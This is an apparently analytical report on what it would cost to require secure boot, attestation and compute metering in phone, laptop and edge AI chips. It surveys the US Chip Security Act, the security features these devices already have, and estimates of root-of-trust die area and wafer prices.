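# The cost of requiring secure governance hardware in phone, laptop and edge AI chips

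## What a mandate would require, and which chips it might reach

AI chips are processors specialised for the matrix arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022, and some legislators and researchers now want functions built into the chips to help enforce such rules. Their proposals draw on three of these functions, called governance features: secure boot, attestation and metering. A mandate would require such features in every chip at or above a performance cutoff.

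Nearly all of the debate concerns data-centre accelerators, the large chips that AI companies install by the thousand. Phones, laptops, cameras and small robots also contain AI chips, in far greater numbers and at far lower prices. A mandate with a low enough cutoff would cover these too, and a cost that is negligible for a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars might matter a good deal for one worth twenty dollars.

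### Secure boot, attestation and metering

Secure boot determines which firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a chip) can run. When the chip powers on, it first runs a short program that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory. That program loads the next piece of firmware and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. It then checks the maker's digital signature on the hash, using a key that the factory burned into the chip. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way; otherwise, the chip halts or enters a recovery mode. An owner who wants to run altered firmware needs either the maker's private key or a flaw in the checking code.

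Attestation lets someone remotely check which chip they are dealing with and which firmware it is running. Each chip holds a unique private key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the firmware hashes it recorded during start-up, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware. The random number prevents an owner from reusing a response the chip signed earlier, when it was running approved firmware.

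Metering uses a circuit or protected firmware to count a chip's operations, or a proxy such as the cycles in which the matrix units are busy. It keeps the total where ordinary software cannot change it, and the chip can then report that total under its attestation signature. The total measures how much computing took place but not its purpose, because a month of answering customers' questions and a month of training could produce similar numbers.

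Metering is of little use without secure boot and attestation, because an owner who can load any firmware can load firmware that reports a false count. Secure boot and attestation both depend on a root of trust, the small block of hardware and fixed code that holds the keys and makes the first check.

Governments want these features mainly because of smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports a mandate, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a more sceptical analysis from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that over a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. The two figures cover different periods and grades of chip, and neither is a very reliable count. Attestation could ease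 the problem, since an exporter who can get a signed answer from each chip has some way of noticing when chips go missing.

Researchers who study limits on AI training also see the hardware as a way to measure how much computing goes into a single model. A law or treaty that caps this amount needs such a measurement, and a rival may not trust the developer's own figures. If every chip in a data centre metered its computing, an inspector could add up the totals.

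### Phone, laptop and edge chips

The neural processor (NPU) in a phone is part of a system-on-chip rather than a separate product. The same piece of silicon holds the processor cores, the graphics and often the modem. The NPU handles jobs like photo processing and speech recognition on battery power. A laptop NPU is also part of a larger chip, but it has more power available. Many current laptop NPUs offer at least 40 trillion operations per second (TOPS) because Microsoft made that the minimum for its Copilot+ PC label. Edge accelerators are a more mixed group, used in cameras, robots, vehicles, appliances and small computers. Some are companion chips that need a host processor, and others are complete systems-on-chip.

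Dividing the smuggling estimate's $5–7 billion by its 140,000 chips gives a price of roughly $36,000–50,000 per data-centre accelerator. In the table below, the prices for the small chips are assumed orders of magnitude, and the memory sizes are typical values.

| | Price | Memory | Connection to other AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerator | About $36,000–50,000 | 80 GB or more of its own fast memory | Dedicated links, 900 GB per second on Nvidia's H100 |
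| Phone NPU | $30–200 for the whole system-on-chip (assumed) | 8–16 GB, shared with the rest of the phone | None beyond Wi-Fi and the mobile network |
| Laptop NPU | $100–500 for the whole system-on-chip (assumed) | 16–32 GB, shared with the rest of the laptop | None beyond Wi-Fi or Ethernet |
| Edge accelerator | $10–300 (assumed) | From a few megabytes on the chip to several GB | Usually none, only a link to one host computer |

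The last column matters because training a large model means splitting the work over many chips that constantly exchange results. A Wi-Fi connection, assumed to run at one gigabit per second, carries 0.125 GB per second, about 1/7,000 of what the H100's links carry.

### Measuring chips: TPP and performance density

A cutoff needs a unit, and the obvious one to borrow comes from US export controls. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in dense TOPS multiplied by the bit length of the operation:

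TPP = dense TOPS × bit length

A 40-TOPS laptop NPU working on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 40 × 8 = 320. Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. The same NPU might manage only 20 TOPS on 16-bit numbers, and 20 × 16 is again 320. "Dense" means that the count excludes the speedup a chip can get from skipping zeros. Makers often advertise the figure with that speedup, which is typically twice as high, so an NPU advertised at 40 TOPS for 8-bit numbers could have a TPP of 160.

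Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from 2022, reaches about 1,979 dense TOPS at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. That is about fifty times the laptop NPU's score, which is far below the main export threshold of 4,800. A laptop chip's official score is higher than its NPU's alone, because the measure adds together all the processing units on a chip, including the graphics cores.

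Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres, which is roughly the area of all logic silicon made with modern transistors. Regulators added it because a buyer can combine many small, efficient chips to do the work of a big one. The H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and so a density of about 19. A laptop system-on-chip with a TPP of 320 and an assumed area of 100 square millimetres has a density of 3.2. However, most of that area is not used for AI. If a rule counted only the NPU, and the NPU occupied an assumed 10 square millimetres, the density would be 32, higher than the H100's. A rule with a low density cutoff therefore has to specify which area counts.

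### The Chip Security Act

The nearest real proposal is the US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga sponsors the House version, H.R. 3447. Its aim is narrower than the researchers' aims. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents it purely as a measure against smuggling advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries, not as a way to limit training.

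The bill has loosened as it has moved through Congress. According to CSIS, the 2025 version required location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of stronger features such as tamper protection and throttling. An early text from the House Select Committee on China defined an acceptable mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure, without giving examples. A July 2025 redline on the House Rules Committee's site added examples, including on-site audits and periodic certifications by American companies.

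The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro had been indicted a week earlier for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The bill met no visible resistance in committee. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reports a voice vote.

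A later text, dated 28 June 2026, is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered as an addition to the House defence bill. It covers products in export classes 3A090 (advanced chips), 4A090 (computers that contain them) and 5A002.z (encryption-capable products of similar power), along with related classes and close equivalents. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require that any such product going abroad carry a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted it. The text allows:

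- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic attestations by a trusted company, usually American, that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based location checks, in which the chip answers a trusted server through secure software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce finds sufficiently convincing

The word "attestation" is a trap for the reader here. In the bill it means a company's formal statement, with no cryptography involved. Only the location check asks anything of the chip itself. And as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, observes of the March version, one mechanism is enough and Commerce decides which, so an exporter might comply without altering a single chip. (Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, is also unhappy that the audits are merely periodic, since a smuggler can move hardware before an inspection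 with a predictable date.)

A rule of construction in the June text says that the Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, but the Act does not expressly forbid them. Two years after enactment, Commerce could require "enhanced" mechanisms, including protection against tampering, and this is the most likely route to something like a compulsory root of trust. The list does not include metering. The June version is also weaker than the March version on verification, requiring it only so far as it is consistent with Commerce's own earlier recommendations rather than "to the maximum extent practicable".

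Those recommendations would have to rest on an analysis of costs, and the later study of enhanced mechanisms would have to cover lost performance, new vulnerabilities and the cost of defeating each method at scale. The official estimate so far, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the government's costs at $12 million over 2026–2031, which pays for ten employees at $240,000 a year. It also puts the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate, which consists of supplying information on request, below the $214 million threshold for such mandates. That figure excludes the cost of the mechanisms themselves, because exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, with no presumption that they will get one, and federal accounting does not treat new licence conditions as a mandate. A requirement on phones sold domestically would not be a condition of an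 export licence, so an official estimate would presumably have to include the cost of the hardware.

Whether the Act becomes law now depends on the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to attach three export-control measures to the bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of 4 December, negotiators expected to release the package within days, and the final wording could differ from the June text.

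### The dispute over feasibility

The main industry objection is that the technology isn't ready. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that costly, unproven features would undermine trust in American chips.

Nvidia belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's staff took a different position in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review, reports that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." This is one interested party's recollection. Foster says that Nvidia put nothing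 in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. But his account fits with other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and points out that modern GPUs already offer remote attestation, which cloud providers use to check that nobody has tampered with a customer's workload.

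The location check needs little beyond that. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the delay sets an upper limit on the distance, because no signal travels faster than light. A round trip of one millisecond through optical fibre puts the chip within about 100 kilometres of the server. CSIS cites critics who say that an adversary could fool such checks with proxies or artificial delays. At least the worry about delays seems too strong for a check based on timing, because added delay can only make a chip look farther away. Stealing the signing key would work better, so the strength of the check depends on how well the root of trust protects that key. Other objections in the CSIS analysis are harder to answer. Some data centres have no outside internet connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing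 response proves very little.

CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100–500 servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server. It compares these sums with the more than $500 million needed to design a leading-edge AI chip, and concludes that chipmakers worry less about the technical expense than about losing foreign customers. Foster's account and the association's warning are therefore more compatible than they appear. A location check by software update is probably feasible and cheap on a chip that already has attestation. A new hardware feature would take longer, since CSIS allows two to three years for a major design change to go from concept through validation.

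### Extending the requirement to small chips

None of these measures would cover phone chips. The June text excludes chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and it requires Commerce to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre products. CSIS reports that the 2025 draft also left out consumer hardware and edge devices. As Faisal describes it, the companion AI Overwatch Act concerns chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line, and the stricter bill that Foster plans for next year would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Other published proposals may cover less powerful chips. A mandate on phone, laptop and edge chips is hypothetical and would go far beyond the present text. Congress would have to drop the data-centre limit, apply the rule to domestic sales, and specifically require secure boot, attestation and metering, where the present text would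 accept an audit.

The evidence on feasibility doesn't necessarily apply to these chips either. The estimate of under $1 million for firmware holds only if the chip can already sign a challenge with a protected key. If a phone or laptop chip can do this, the main new expense may be metering. An accelerator in a $30 camera may have no protected key and may never connect to the internet. In that case a firmware update would not be enough, and the maker would have to change the silicon or add a second chip.

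## Listing what phones, laptops and edge chips already contain

A mandate adds cost only where a chip lacks a required feature, so a cost estimate has to begin with an inventory of existing features. Most phones and laptops already have secure boot and some form of attestation, because their makers wanted these features for payments, theft protection and corporate security. Edge accelerators vary much more in which of these features they have. As far as the makers' documents show, none of these chips meters its neural processor.

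| Device class | Secure boot | Device identity key | Attestation service | Protected counter | Metering of the neural processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Yes, though owners can unlock some models | Yes, but Android's rules limit its use for tracking | Yes, under Google's root key | Yes, for software versions | None documented |
| iPhone | Yes | Yes, for the life of the device | Yes, through Apple's servers | Yes, for passcode attempts | None documented |
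| Windows laptop | Usually on, but the owner can usually turn it off | Yes, in the TPM | Yes, if the owner or employer sets it up | Yes, in the TPM | None documented |
| Edge accelerator | Often optional and off | Sometimes, but the product maker may have to install it | Rarely | Sometimes | None known |

A protected counter here means any stored number that ordinary software cannot lower, whatever it counts now. A meter would need one to store its total.

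### Phones

An Android 17 phone must meet the requirements in the Android Open Source Project's *1. Introduction* to be compatible. One of them is Verified Boot, which extends secure boot's chain of checks to the partition that holds Android. If a check fails, the phone must not finish starting unless the user agrees to continue.

Some Android phones let the owner unlock the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and install altered software. The phone must erase the owner's data when it is unlocked, and its attestation then reports that it is unlocked. Android's secure boot therefore lets a verifier detect unapproved software but does not always prevent it from running. A mandate that allowed only approved firmware would have to forbid unlocking or cover only the lower layers of firmware, which usually stay locked.

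Android's rules are also weaker for firmware outside the operating system. They require a phone to block rollback to older versions of Android's own partitions, but only recommend this protection for components that store their own firmware, such as the modem or camera. A neural processor that stores its own firmware would presumably be covered only by the recommendation. The phone's owner could then reinstall an old, validly signed version with a known flaw in the metering code.

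Phones with a secure lock screen must also support key attestation. When an app, such as a bank's, asks the phone to create a key pair, the phone does so in its trusted execution environment. Google (2026) describes this environment as a small, separate operating system that the hardware isolates from Android, although both run on the same processor. The trusted environment issues a certificate that lists facts about the new key and the phone, and signs it with an attestation key that Android cannot read. The bank's server then follows a chain of certificates up to a root key that Google controls, and checks that Google has not revoked any of the certificates.

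According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, a valid certificate chain proves that the key is in hardware that Google believes to be secure and that it has the properties listed in the certificate. Those properties include the Android version, the security patch level, whether the bootloader is locked, and a hash of everything that Verified Boot protects. Phones without Google's app store may fall outside the scheme. Their makers can set up their own root keys, though Google knows of none that have done so.

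Android's privacy rules would hinder a regulator who wanted to track individual chips. Phone makers must prevent attestation keys from serving as permanent device identifiers. Proof of a serial number or of the IMEI (the number that identifies a phone to mobile networks) is optional, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*. The attestation format also includes a temporary identifier, which the phone computes from a secret in its hardware, the identity of the requesting app and a number that changes every 30 days. Over five years, one app would receive about 60 different values and could not link them. Because the hardware secret is permanent and unique, allowing tracking would require a change in policy but no new silicon.

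Apple puts its root of trust in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor within the system-on-chip of every iPhone since the 5s. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, this processor has its own secure boot process. During manufacturing, each Enclave generates a random secret and burns it into the chip's fuses, and Apple keeps no copy.

iPhones and iPads released since autumn 2020 add a companion storage chip with protected counters. When someone enters a passcode, the storage chip first raises the count by one and only then checks the entry. If the count passes the limit, the chip erases the data needed to unlock the phone. This is a good model for tamper-resistant counting, but the counter itself would make a poor meter. It has 8 bits, so it cannot count beyond 255, and a correct passcode resets it to zero.

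Apple's attestation depends on a server for each request. According to Apple's *Attestation process security*, the Enclave signs the firmware hashes, the requester's fresh code and identifiers of the main circuit board, and the phone sends these to Apple. Apple's servers look up the device's manufacturing record, compare the hashes with those of official releases, and issue a certificate containing only the properties they could confirm. If they cannot verify that the device is genuine Apple hardware, they issue no certificate. Requests normally come from an organisation's device-management system or through a configuration that someone installs on the phone, so a regulator could not simply query any privately owned iPhone.

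### Laptops

Most Windows laptops keep their cryptographic keys in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard kind of security processor. Microsoft says a TPM can be a dedicated chip or firmware. Windows 11 officially requires TPM 2.0, so nearly every recent Windows laptop has one. Each TPM holds a unique key, which Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview* describes as burned into the chip, and stores measurements of each piece of software that loads during start-up.

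The measurements go into special registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. When a new component loads, the TPM combines its hash with the existing value and hashes the result:

new value = hash(old value followed by the component's hash)

An attacker would have to run the hash function backwards to hide a component that has already loaded, which is infeasible. According to Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health*, a verifier requests the register values and a log of what loaded after start-up. The verifier can then recompute the register values from the log and check that they match. TPM 2.0 also provides counters that only go up, which suit a meter better than the iPhone's passcode counter.

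A TPM records what loaded but does not stop anything from loading. Secure Boot, a separate function of the laptop's start-up firmware, does that, and most laptops let the owner turn it off. Having a TPM also does not guarantee that a laptop can perform attestation, which means proving to an outsider what it loaded. A laptop that fails Microsoft's readiness check cannot do so. The check confirms, among other things, that the TPM responds to commands, valid start-up logs exist, the registers match and the laptop can retrieve the necessary certificates.

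Pluton is Microsoft's newer design, a security processor inside the main chip that can act as the TPM. Microsoft lists it in AMD's Ryzen 6000 and later series, Intel's Core Ultra 200V and later ranges, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3 and X series. These include many of the chips in Copilot+ PCs, so the laptops with the fastest neural processors also tend to have the newest roots of trust. A falling cutoff would reach those laptops first. Microsoft writes Pluton's firmware and can update it through Windows Update, so in principle it could add governance functions this way. But an update cannot add a hardware connection between Pluton and the neural processor if the chip lacks one.

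On Ryzen 6000 and Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3 machines, Microsoft lets the laptop maker decide whether to enable Pluton or even offer the option, and a maker may choose a separate TPM as the default. Counting Pluton chips would therefore overstate how many laptops use Pluton. Laptops with Pluton off or absent usually have another TPM, so it would also be a mistake to count them as lacking a root of trust.

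### Edge accelerators

No single company sets the rules for edge products the way Google, Apple and Microsoft do for phones and laptops. The chipmaker usually provides separate security features and leaves the product maker to combine them. The comparison below covers five products. The prices are assumed, and the security entries are a first pass that anyone preparing an actual estimate would need to confirm for each part number and firmware release.

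| Product | Advertised speed | Price (assumed) | Secure boot | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots | 67 TOPS, counting the speedup from skipping zeros | $250 for the kit | Optional, off as shipped | Parts available through a firmware TPM, which the product maker must set up |
| Hailo-8, a companion chip for cameras and small computers | 26 TOPS | $110 on a Raspberry Pi add-on board | The host loads the firmware at each start, and the chip probably checks a signature | None known |
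| Google Coral USB Accelerator, a plug-in device | 4 TOPS | $60 | None known; the host loads the firmware | None known |
| Rockchip RK3588, a system-on-chip for small computers and appliances | 6 TOPS | $30–40 for the chip | Optional, off on typical hobbyist boards | None known |
| Espressif ESP32-S3, a microcontroller that can run very small models | No official figure; roughly 0.01 TOPS | $1–2 for the chip | Optional, off as shipped | None known, though it can protect a signing key |

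Among these five products, a higher price does not reliably mean better security features. The cheapest can enforce secure boot and protect a signing key, while the Coral device, which costs perhaps thirty times as much, is not known to do either. The Jetson is the most capable of the five, but it ships with secure boot off because its buyers are developers who expect to load their own software.

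Turning the feature on typically means generating a signing key, burning its hash into one-time fuses on every unit, and signing all later firmware with that key. Because the fuses can't be reset, a maker that loses the key can no longer update its products. If the key leaks, anyone who obtains it can sign firmware for them. A camera company with a dozen staff may never have managed such a key, so the feature may be expensive for it to use even when it adds nothing to the cost of the chip.

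Companion chips raise a further problem because the host computer's attestation covers only the host. A camera with a Hailo-8 accelerator might prove that its main processor started approved software, and that software might have loaded approved firmware into the accelerator. But the proof no longer applies if someone moves the accelerator to another computer. A rule that applies to the accelerator wherever it is installed would need a key inside that chip.

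Products with no root of trust can use a secure element, a small separate chip that stores keys. In *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024) list several already on sale, including Microchip's ATECC608A. They also built an integrated alternative that occupies 1.7 square millimetres on an older manufacturing process.

### What existing attestation leaves out

Attestations from two identical phones would look the same, apart from identifiers, keys and dates, even if one phone had run its neural processor at full speed for a month and the other had left its own idle. Android's certificate allows only a fixed list of fields, none of which concerns the neural processor. The properties that Apple can attest are similar: serial number, hardware identifier, firmware and system versions, and a few security settings on Macs. Android's certificate also describes the phone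 only at the moment the phone created the key, so a program that takes control of the phone an hour later does not change the certificate.

Adding a field would be fairly easy, since the Android Open Source Project has already revised the format several times, most recently to version 500. Producing a trustworthy number for it would be harder. Neural processors often contain counters that help programmers tune their software, but a meter also needs a protected path from such a counter to the part of the chip that signs.

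Apple's chips come closest to having such a path. Since the A14 and M1, the Neural Engine (Apple's name for its neural processor) has had a secure mode for recognising faces and other biometric data. A hardware controller switches the engine between the Secure Enclave's tasks and other tasks, and clears its state at each switch. So the root of trust and the neural processor can already work together under hardware control. However, Apple describes this only as a way to keep biometric data private, and mentions no record of how much work the engine does.

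Another difficulty is that none of the keys belong to a regulator. Google controls the root for Android, Apple controls what its servers certify for an iPhone, and TPM makers certify their own keys. A government could accept these companies' certificates, which would add little to hardware costs but would make enforcement depend on the companies' cooperation. That may be tolerable for American companies under American law, but much less so for a treaty between rivals, in which each side would have to trust certificates issued by the other's firms. The alternative is to put a separate regulatory key in every chip, which would require changing the production process even for phones that already have excellent security.

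Phone security is also designed for a different threat. It protects the owner from thieves and malicious software, so it can reasonably give the owner some control, such as the right to unlock a bootloader. Under a mandate, the owner is the person who might cheat, and has unlimited time alone with the device. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that leading firms' chips have many of the features needed for governance, but that commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Its proposals concern data-centre chips, but the point applies at least as strongly to phones.

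There is some evidence that these attacks are practical. According to Android Developers, Google revokes attestation keys when they leak, and some leaks appear on social media and other public sites. Newer phones avoid the problem of leaked factory keys by generating their own attestation keys, which a Google server certifies. Phones that launch with Android 16 must use this method, though the Android Open Source Project says it became compulsory with Android 15. Older phones will keep their factory keys for as long as they are in use.

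How much this weakness matters depends on what a regulator wants to know. Existing attestation is probably good enough for a rough count of phones running approved firmware. It is weaker as evidence against an owner who has a strong reason to cheat, and for that use the estimate should include the cost of hardening it.

### Total cost and added cost

The total cost of a set of governance features is what they would cost in a chip that had none of them. The added cost is what a mandate would make the maker spend beyond its existing plans. For a single feature, the added cost per chip, averaged over a whole product class, is:

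(share of chips without the feature × cost of building it in) + (share with it switched off × cost of switching it on)

The inputs in this example are assumed, purely to show the arithmetic. Suppose 1.2 billion phones are sold each year, a root of trust costs $0.40 per phone, and a meter costs $0.05. An estimate that counts both features as new in every phone gives 1.2 billion × $0.45 = $540 million a year. If 95% of the phones already have a working root of trust, only 60 million need one, at a cost of $24 million. All 1.2 billion need the meter, which adds $60 million. The added cost is then $84 million a year, so the first estimate was more than six times too high.

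For edge chips, by contrast, the estimate is likely to be too low. Suppose 100 million chips a year all have secure boot in silicon, but 80% ship with it turned off, and burning in keys during production costs $0.25 per unit. An estimate that assumes every chip that supports secure boot has it turned on would put the added cost at zero. The actual cost would be 100 million × 0.8 × $0.25 = $20 million a year, plus the one-off cost to each product maker of setting up its signing keys.

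The inventory should therefore record whether each feature is absent, present but off, on but usable only by the maker, or on and open to an outside verifier. A recent iPhone's attestation falls somewhere between the last two, since Apple lets employers and schools rely on it but decides what to certify. Opening it fully to outside verifiers would take an agreement with Apple and some server work, but no extra silicon.

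## Estimating the added die area and its price

A chip without a usable root of trust needs extra silicon to get one. Published designs suggest this would take about 0.5 to 2 square millimetres, depending on the manufacturing process, and cost roughly 4 to 54 cents per chip. A phone processor would grow by about 1%, but a very small edge chip could grow by 30% or more, even though the extra silicon would cost only a few cents.

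The estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose a root-of-trust design and find its gate count.
2. Convert the gates to square millimetres for the chip's manufacturing process, leaving room for wiring.
3. Add memory and fuses, which gate counts often omit.
4. Multiply by the price of a finished wafer per square millimetre.
5. Correct for yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

The first three steps amount to:

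area = (gates × area per gate ÷ share of the space that gates can fill) + memory + fuses

The gates in this formula are gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the area of one simple logic gate in a given process, so a large cell counts as several. The result covers only secure boot and attestation. A meter would need additional area.

### How large a root of trust is

Chipmakers rarely publish the size of their own security blocks, so the best figures come from two open-source designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan.

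AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia develop Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. The complete design has 1,640,145 gates, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). About 62% of the gates do cryptography or store and move keys. The rest make up processor cores and interfaces to the surrounding chip.

Putting Microsoft's count of 1.64 million gates straight into the formula almost certainly gives too small an area. If a simple gate at 5 nm occupies about 0.03 square micrometres (assumed), the gates take 0.05 mm², or 0.07 mm² if they fill 70% of the space (also assumed). That is less than the logic in just one part of Caliptra, the part that handles quantum-resistant cryptography. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives that part's area at 5 nm as 0.1096 mm², of which 0.0860 mm² is logic and 0.0236 mm² is memory. Microsoft probably counted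 cells of every size as one gate each, while the formula needs gate equivalents.

A safer estimate starts from Adam's Bridge, whose area is known. According to *AdamsBridge SCA Presentation*, it is about 3.4 times the size of Caliptra's elliptic-curve block, which does the conventional signatures, so the elliptic-curve block takes about 0.03 mm². CHIPS Alliance specifies 256 KiB of working memory and 48 KiB of read-only memory for Caliptra 1.0. Adam's Bridge fits about 58 KiB of memory into 0.0236 mm², and at the same density Caliptra's combined 304 KiB would take 0.12 mm².

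| Part of Caliptra | Area at 5 nm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant and elliptic-curve blocks, without the former's memory | 0.12 mm² | Published area and ratio |
| Other logic | 0.07 mm² | Assumes these two blocks make up the whole 62% |
| Room for wiring | 0.08 mm² | Assumes gates fill 70% of the space |
| Memory, including that of Adam's Bridge | 0.15 mm² | Published sizes, at Adam's Bridge's density |
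| Fuses | 0.06 mm² | Assumes they are as large as at 22 nm |
| Total | 0.48 mm² | |

The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the table leaves out some smaller cryptographic blocks and Caliptra 2.1 may need more memory than version 1.0. Doubling the main memory would bring the total to 0.6 mm².

This fits reasonably well with the only direct statement about the whole block's area. An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis, for its article *Caliptra*, that the original design took "well under 1mm2" at 7 nm. The team kept it small by leaving out firmware updates, fallback copies, TPM functions and transfers of ownership. Caliptra 2.1 later added ownership transfer and recovery, as well as the quantum-resistant cryptography. A budget of 1 mm² is therefore a cautious round figure for a modern process, perhaps twice what the design needs.

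A minimal version could save much of the cryptographic area by omitting some of the protection against side-channel attacks, which recover a secret key from variations in a chip's power use or timing. *AdamsBridge SCA Presentation* reports that this protection makes Adam's Bridge six times larger. Without it, the block would take only about 0.02 mm². An unprotected block would be risky for attestation, because the owner has physical access to the chip and may want its signing key. Secure boot checks signatures with a public key, so it has no secret to steal. A low-cost chip could therefore check firmware with an unprotected quantum-resistant block and sign attestations with a protected elliptic-curve block, which is almost no larger than an unprotected one. However, a future quantum computer could forge those attestations.

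OpenTitan is larger because its main version, Earl Grey, is a complete security chip with its own external connections. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) lists 2.470 million gate equivalents of logic and 1.867 million of memory and other ready-made blocks. These figures are approximate because they come from an automated run that logged several errors and missed its speed target.

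| Block | Thousand gate equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Main working memory | 740 | 17% |
| Pad ring (the chip's external connections) | 551 | 13% |
| KMAC, a hashing engine | 473 | 11% |
| One-time fuses and their controller | 403 | 9% |
| OTBN, an arithmetic engine for signatures | 392 | 9% |
| Processor core | 263 | 6% |
| Everything else | 1,516 | 35% |

A root of trust inside a larger chip doesn't need the pad ring. It also doesn't need most of the USB, serial and other external interfaces, which come to as much as 468 thousand gate equivalents. OpenTitan made similar cuts in Darjeeling, its version for integration into other chips, though it also added circuits for exchanging data with the host. Ciani and colleagues say that OTBN could also be removed, because the processor can check signatures in software, though more slowly. The delay presumably matters little in a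 camera that restarts once a month. Removing all of these leaves about 2,930 thousand gate equivalents, roughly a third less than the original. The hashing engine is harder to remove because OpenTitan uses it to check its own read-only memory and to derive keys.

The OpenTitan total seems to exclude flash memory, since the results list a flash controller with no memory attached. Ciani and colleagues built OpenTitan into a 22 nm chip without embedded flash and used ordinary memory to imitate it. Even after they cut the main storage from 2 MB to 64 KB, this memory and its controller took up about 35% of the root of trust's area, or 0.6 mm². A product maker could save some of this area by keeping firmware in the device's existing storage and loading it in smaller pieces.

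The same chip can be used to check the conversion from gates to area. Without its pad ring, OpenTitan has 3.785 million gate equivalents, which would occupy 0.76 mm² at 22 nm, assuming 0.2 µm² each. The actual block, without the imitation flash, occupies about 1.1 mm², so the circuits fill roughly 70% of the space. The formula works well enough when the starting figure is actually in gate equivalents.

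### The price of a square millimetre

Foundries, which make chips for other companies, sell silicon by the wafer. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of 70,686 mm², so a $20,000 wafer costs 28 cents per mm².

| Process | Reported wafer price | Price per mm², before yield loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | About $30,000 | 42 cents |
| 3 nm | $20,000–27,000 | 28–38 cents |
| 5 nm | $15,000–17,000 | 21–24 cents |
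| 7 nm | $9,300–10,000 | 13–14 cents |
| 22–28 nm | $1,500–5,000 | 2–7 cents |

These prices are all leaks or analysts' estimates. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays two conflicting reports of what TSMC, the largest foundry, charges for a 3 nm wafer. One puts the price at around $20,000 and the other at $25,000–27,000. The second explicitly includes N3P, the variant that many recent phone chips use, so the higher range is probably more accurate for those chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives about $18,500 for 3 nm and $15,000 for 5 nm, but notes that prices vary with the customer and order size.

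The 7 nm figures are older. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reports a 2020 model from the Georgetown research centre that put a 7 nm wafer at $9,346 and a 5 nm wafer at $16,988. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives similar historical prices of $10,000 for 7 nm and $16,000 for 5 nm.

Estimates for the next few years should allow for rising wafer prices. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported in June 2026 that TSMC was raising prices for 7 nm and every newer process, apparently by 5–10%. A month later, FN News (2026) reported another 5–10% rise on advanced processes from 2027. If both rises were 10%, a $27,000 wafer would cost about $32,700, or 46 cents per square millimetre.

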